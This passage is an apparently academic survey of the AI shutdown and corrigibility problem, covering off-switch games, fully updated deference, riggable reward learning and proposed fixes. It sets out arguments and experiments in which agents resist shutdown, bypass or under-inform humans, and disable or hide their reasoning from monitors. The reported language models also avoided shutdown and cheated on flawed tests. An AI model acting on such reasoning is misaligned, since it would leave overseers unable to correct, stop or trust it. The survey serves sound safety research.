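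A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing features. Milli and colleagues have it follow the first ten orders unconditionally and check, for each one, whether a maximum likelihood robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. That second robot should nearly always obey. If it often would not, the first robot probably has the wrong features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this rule reduced the losses from missing features and did no harm when the features were right.

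### When the agent knows something the human does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption and finds that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its reward function.

In their main example, an agent writes code to delete some files. The code works with either an old or a new version of the operating system, and only the agent knows which. Only the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0. Running it earns:

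| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. A human with version 1.0 expects a reward of −1 from running the code and says no, while a human with version 2.0 expects 2 and says yes. The average reward is 1.

The human and the agent can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and requests approval only when the code is modern. Running legacy code earns 1 on average. Because the human knows the plan, they can infer from a request that the code is modern. They then say yes with version 2.0 and no with version 1.0, which earns 2.5 on average. The whole plan earns 1.75 on average, and Garber and colleagues prove that no plan earns more. Under this plan, the agent runs legacy code on version 2.0 for a reward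 of −1, which a fully informed human would have stopped.

If the agent could tell the human what kind of code it had written, the human could make the right decision in all four cases. The average reward would be 2, and the agent could always wait. In general, the agent can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to the human's. If the human can report everything to the agent, the agent never needs to defer.

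Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In another version of the example, the computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always waiting, which earns 1. If the human sees the whole number, always waiting earns 1.17, but the agent can earn 1.33 by running type A code without asking. It then asks only about type B code, which a human who knows the exact version can approve in the two cases where it works and reject in the one where it does great harm. The human's extra knowledge therefore makes it worthwhile for the agent to ask less often.

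Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the agent more messages to choose from, or the human fewer, can make the agent wait in fewer situations. This is partly because waiting is itself a message, as in the file example. But an agent may also defer less to a better-informed human who ignores what the waiting implies. Giving such a human more information can even lower the reward, which could give the agent a reason to keep the human less informed.

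Garber and colleagues argue that the reward function in the model may leave out some of what people want, so an agent that maximizes it by avoiding shutdown could do harm that the model omits. This is their reply to a possible objection, that bypassing the human doesn't matter because the agent does so only when it increases the human's expected reward.

### Shutting down when it should

An agent can also influence the human before the human decides. Carey and Everitt (2023) allow for this in *Human Control*, using a model where the agent acts, the human then may request shutdown, and the agent chooses how to respond. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, judging by what the human has observed.

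A shutdown-aligned agent need not be under human control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down at the right times, but a user who simply wanted it to obey would get no obedience. They therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability, with three requirements:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it.
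- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever it is needed.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

1. Its observations tell it what the human values.
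2. Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. It knows everything the human has observed.

The agent in the file example does not meet the fourth condition, because only the human sees the version number. The third condition rules out the mistaken requests that reduce the value of deferring in the off-switch game.

Carey and Everitt also prove when a shutdown-aligned agent will keep the human vigilant and obey the requests it actually receives. It must be cautious, control its own shutdown and not shut down every time. It must also be uncertain enough to think, whenever the human requests shutdown, that shutdown might be better. An agent that has learned the human's values and knows what the human has seen can meet this requirement only if every request is justified. Otherwise, it will recognize some requests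 as mistakes and have no reason to follow them.

### People who cannot rank two options

Some apparent mistakes come from how researchers collect feedback. In most preference data, people must pick one of two options, even when each is better in a different way. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this forced choice can make a perfectly rational person look unreliable.

For example, suppose a customer service worker cares about money and goodwill. Compared with no refund, a refund scores 2 lower on money and 2 higher on goodwill. When forced to choose, the worker gives goodwill an average weight of 0.6, but the weight varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The refund is better by 0.4 at the average weight, and the worker chooses it about 84 percent of the time. An agent that is certain of the average weights concludes that the worker is wrong the other 16 percent of the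 time. For this agent, deferring is worth 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.34 and refunding immediately is worth 0.4, so it does not ask.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that neither option is better. The agent then learns several reward functions for the same person, here one for money and one for goodwill, and rejects an option only if another is better overall by both measures. In their model, deferring to a rational human is always acceptable. This result is weaker than the one for a single reward function. In the refund example, an immediate refund is also acceptable, because it is better on goodwill. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either refunding immediately or asking the worker first.

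They also argue that the agent must represent its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, agents learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to defer. Agents that kept only the best-fitting reward function never deferred. Agents that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

For direct shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues rely on a strict order of priorities instead of uncertainty. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and considers its tasks only when there is a tie. A large fixed reward for complying would not be enough. If compliance were worth 100 and each task 1, an agent that could complete 101 more tasks by staying on would disobey. They leave open how to build the priority order into a real system. Putting the command where it should have priority may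 not work. In an experiment they cite, most language models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences. He starts from a theorem restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. The off-switch game deals with this by making the agent expect better results when the human can press the button. Thornley's agent would instead have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, it would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

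## What happens to deference when uncertainty shrinks or is wrong

An agent that explores over reward hypotheses uses up the uncertainty that makes it defer. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the human misjudges it 5 percent of the time. Under the threshold rule from the off-switch game, the agent defers only until it is 95 percent sure that the action is good:

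| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.97 | 9.4 | 9.2 |

If the action really is good, evidence about the human's preferences tends to move the agent down this table. At 0.97, it stops asking.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent with three equally likely hypotheses about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch.

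The agent concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it guesses between the other two products, it will be right half the time. If it lets the programmer switch it off, humans will pursue what they want themselves. Suppose they would achieve 60 percent of what the agent could achieve if it knew the goal. Shutdown is then better than guessing, and the agent accepts it if those are its only options. But it may also be able to stay on, find out which of the two products humans want, and then make it, which would achieve nearly 100 percent.

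The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky adds that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may happen well before it is certain. If the agent can foresee that point, it can protect itself now to make sure it gets there.

Designers may struggle to keep an agent both uncertain and deferential. The agent has reason to defer only if the human's behavior is informative about reward, and it can then learn from watching that behavior and become less uncertain. If no evidence could ever settle the question, the agent will maximize the average of the remaining reward functions, just as it would maximize a fixed goal.

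### Getting the information another way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of the off-switch game, where the human's decision is the only source of information about reward. An agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example above, suppose the agent starts at 0.60 and can investigate on its own, with probability $e'$ of reaching the wrong conclusion. This plan is worth $10(0.6 - e')$, while deferring is worth 5.5. If the agent would be wrong only 1 percent of the time, investigating is worth 5.9, so the agent gains by disabling the switch whenever doing so reduces its payoff by less than 0.4. Deference thus depends on the agent's other sources of information as well as its uncertainty, as *The Veto Variable* also points out.

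Playing the game more than once has a similar effect. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, A and B. The agent proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single round the agent would comply, since it has learned that A is harmful. But with 99 rounds left, it can stay on, do nothing now, and propose B in the next round. If B is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round and the human answers correctly, staying on has an expected value of 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0.

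Adding a third answer to the game removes this incentive. The human can say "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent on. A human who thinks B might be good will say "wait", so an instruction to shut down implies that no available action is worth taking.

The post then relaxes two more assumptions. People make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans, so the agent has more reason to overrule them. The human could instead approve one small step at a time, but then the agent has to ask constantly, and a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. Once the agent is penalized for asking questions, the best policy skips some of them.

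In most of these cases, the agent pauses or looks for more information instead of carrying out the plan the human rejected. The post suggests that this behavior may be close enough to corrigibility to prevent the worst outcomes. A reader replied that small steps are not necessarily safe to approve, since nobody could judge a plan from the individual bits the agent sends over the internet. The same reader argued that human mistakes do little harm if the agent knows exactly how people err, and that the greater danger is an agent with a wrong model of human error or a wrong prior over what people value.

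### Whether the agent is right to stop deferring

If the agent's probabilities are accurate, it should stop deferring when the probability that an action is good is 0.97. In 100 such decisions, acting every time earns 970 from the good actions and loses 30 on the bad ones, a total of 940. Deferring every time earns 920, because the human blocks about three bad actions but also about five good ones.

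But suppose the agent is right only 70 percent of the time when it assigns a probability of 97 percent. Acting then earns an average of 4 per decision, and deferring earns 6.5. The agent still calculates 9.4 for acting and 9.2 for deferring, because it uses the same faulty probabilities to decide whether to defer. It therefore acts without asking the human, whose objections might have revealed the fault.

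*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a reply to Yudkowsky from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell says a designer should never give an agent a prior like the one in the paperclip example, which assigns zero probability to everything humans might want apart from three office supplies. He says that an agent with a broad prior would converge on something close to the truth, and that even an agent whose final reward function is slightly wrong might serve people far better than they could serve themselves. He also argues that staying on to observe is an action, which the agent should propose to the human unless that action is certain to be harmless.

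Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down would leave the agent's final estimate far from human values. If someone did find the right rule, people would never need to correct the agent. They still could not correct it, though, so a designer who left out one line of the rule could not add it later. According to the essay, the crux is whether the agent's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would fix.

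Evidence cannot correct a model that assigns the truth zero probability. It also cannot distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behavior, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's examples. Some researchers are still optimistic that models of human psychology can improve fast enough to keep each generation of agents safe. Others would have the agent learn as much as possible before deployment, so that people can inspect what it has learned. Under both approaches, the agent defers for a limited time, which may be long enough to be useful.

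*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first reason matters because the off-switch result rests on the theorem that free information never makes a choice worse on average. That theorem applies to agents that maximize expected reward and update by Bayes' rule, but agents that follow some other decision rules can refuse free information.

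### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a case where an agent is uncertain about reward and still ignores the off switch. The agent chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The reward of the risky action is $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus:

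| $\theta$ | True reward, risky action | Reward according to the faulty agent | Reward, safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

A correct agent follows the human's orders because they reveal $\theta$. A faulty agent is just as uncertain about $\theta$, but it takes the risky action whatever the human says, because that action looks better to it under both hypotheses. The case where the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1 has probability 0.05 and reduces the expected reward by 2.5. Even if the human always gives the right order, the expected reward is −1.05, compared with 1.5 for an agent that is never faulty.

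Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help. The faulty agent expects either 2 or 54 from continuing, so shutdown looks worse whatever it believes about $\theta$. It treats an order to shut down as one of the human's occasional mistakes. The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it assumes the agent's posterior is correct.

Carey considers several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can first order the safe action and then order shutdown if the agent disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. But if there is a route that avoids the place where the human can give the shutdown order, the faulty agent takes it.
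- If programmers attach a large reward to shutting down, correct agents shut down too and nobody gains anything.
- If the agent gets the reward on shutdown that it would have expected from continuing, it has no reason to resist once it reaches the button. However, it will avoid the button if doing so brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts from dismantling it.

Milli and colleagues' test for missing features can also fail. Their agent obeys for a while and checks whether its model explains the orders. Carey imagines an agent that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. Its model predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the test and then does harm indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will never shut down.

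Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify and that still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong. The rest of the agent must also have no incentive to remove or evade the module. The example shows that a single error can stop reward uncertainty from producing deference, but not how common such errors would be.

### Steering what it learns

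So far, the agent's evidence about reward has been undistorted, but an agent that learns while it acts may be able to influence that evidence. A correct Bayesian agent gains nothing by trying, because no choice of question changes the probability it expects, on average, to assign to a hypothesis after hearing the answer. For example, if it gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and asks a question that will settle whether the hypothesis is true, it expects that probability to become 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, which still averages 0.6.

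Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process unriggable if it has this property for the whole reward function. From any point in the process, the expected value of the reward function the agent will end up with,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]\big],$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $h$ is the complete history of actions and observations.

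Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother even if doing so subtracts 1 from the reward for either career, because 9 is more than 1. Yet under either reward function, asking the father would have been better. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind, and that for every riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions leads the agent to accept one.

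Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward function for a white win with the one for a black win, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because it is easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

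A stronger condition prevents this. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions and the agent can only learn which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. It fails if the parents answer independently. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career would depend on which parent the child asked.

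Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process is also uninfluenceable on average if the set of possible environments is large enough, though this may require strange reward functions. In the example with independent parents, one solution gives a family where both parents say "banker" a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. A standard agent accepts the first answer it gets. A counterfactual agent follows the answer the mother would give if asked, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as correct.

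| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it knows both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking so that the banker's reward keeps its weight of one half. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

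The counterfactual method works for any learning process. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour could write its own. Doing so would be pointless if its goal were instead the reward people would have written had they never switched it on. But designers must define everything in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Preventing the agent from rigging the process therefore also makes it harder for people to fix a mistake in it.

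### Exploring to serve a goal or to question it

An agent might also come out of training with a fixed goal and no uncertainty about it. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The agent may learn to look for the arrow instead. If it does, then in a larger maze with the arrow and the end in different places, it will explore corridors to find the arrow, but it will not try both places to find out which one the developers meant.

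Exploring capabilities without exploring objectives can worsen a mismatch between the agent's objective and the human's, because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong place. Suppose the right destination is worth 10 units of reward and the wrong one 0. An agent that thinks each is equally likely to be right would give up as much as 5 units to ask which it is, while an agent already certain of the answer would give up nothing.

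One researcher replied that exploring objectives needs no new principle. The agent should have a probability distribution over objectives and use value of information, as it does for anything else. The researcher argued that an agent can't properly explore objectives without a distribution, just as it can't properly explore a maze without some expectation of what the maze might contain. The response was that nobody knows which distribution to use, how to train an agent to act on it, or how to check that the training has succeeded.

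The same researcher distinguished exploration that developers build into training from exploration that a trained agent does on its own. Novelty bonuses and RUNE's bonus are the first kind. They determine what data the agent trains on, and developers can use them regardless of what goal the agent has acquired. They do not guarantee that the trained agent will ask about its goal after deployment.

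### Putting deference before the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, suggests a way to build a priority order like the one Benavoli and colleagues called for. The design has five separate reward functions, in descending order of weight:

1. deference, which is 1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting or shutting down without it;
2. keeping the off switch working;
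3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible side effects;
5. the ordinary task, whose reward must lie between $-B$ and $B$.

For a single decision, one condition on the weights is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

With $B = 10$, weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 satisfy the condition. Acting without permission then loses 200, while the agent could gain at most 160 from lying, side effects and the task together. The agent that was 97 percent sure of its action would gain 0.2 by acting and lose 200, so it waits, regardless of how confident it is or how reliable the human is.

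Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits, preserves the off switch and tells the truth. If the agent learns the five functions imperfectly, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors. The agent is guaranteed to do more good than harm only if the human also requests shutdown when it is needed. Always waiting has drawbacks when the agent knows better or the human is busy.

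The guarantee for many decisions does not cover agents that plan far ahead. It requires every safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and $B\alpha_5$. The margin for side effects is smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The agent must therefore give the next step's reward less than a ninth of the weight of the current one.

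Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with any goal and changes how the agent pursues it. The agent first gains the ability to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal at no cost. Let $Q(s, a, \text{refuse})$ be the return it would expect under the original goal if it took action $a$ and refused. The new reward is

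$$R_C = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts}],$$

where $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

Consider an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks all requests. With illustrative values and a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
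|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 4 | 8.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Press the button first, accept | 6 | 6.1 |

The detour is pointless because the agent's reward assumes that it could refuse anyway. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing.

Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to prevent updates and does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof requires that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has, and that blocking updates has at least a slight downside for the agent. An extension penalizes creating other agents that would resist correction, but the designer must know which actions create them.

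Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could complete only by exploiting flaws in the tests. He told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent. The models still cheated on 92 percent of the tasks. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment does not show what training on the transformed reward would do.

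Unlike the off-switch game, the method does not require the agent to be trying to satisfy a human, but it gives the agent no new reason to find out what the human wants. The agent in the maze would still walk to the arrow, though it would accept a correction on the way. If the goal meets Hudson's conditions, applying the transformation to an assistance game might produce an agent that asks questions and also accepts correction when its prior is wrong.

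### How much resistance to expect

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, from June 2026, argues that researchers have not yet shown it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A shutdown request gives the agent evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also value honoring the request in itself.

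The example at the start of this section can test the first point. If the agent is 97 percent sure that its action is good and a human who errs 5 percent of the time objects, its probability falls to

$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.05}{0.97 \times 0.05 + 0.03 \times 0.95} = 0.63.$$

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, continuing is still worth 2.6, so the agent ignores the request. As in the off-switch game, a large enough possible loss would make the agent comply, but only if it thinks a disaster is possible. Carey's faulty agent doesn't think one is, so the same request has no effect on it.

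The paper also finds the experimental evidence limited. In one study, 13 leading models solved math problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so they reveal little about what a model would do when much more was at stake.

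Some remedies also reduce performance. Based on Thornley's proposal, researchers have trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one small grid, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while the neutral agent presses it only about half the time. Adding more coins to the longer run can make the performance loss arbitrarily large.
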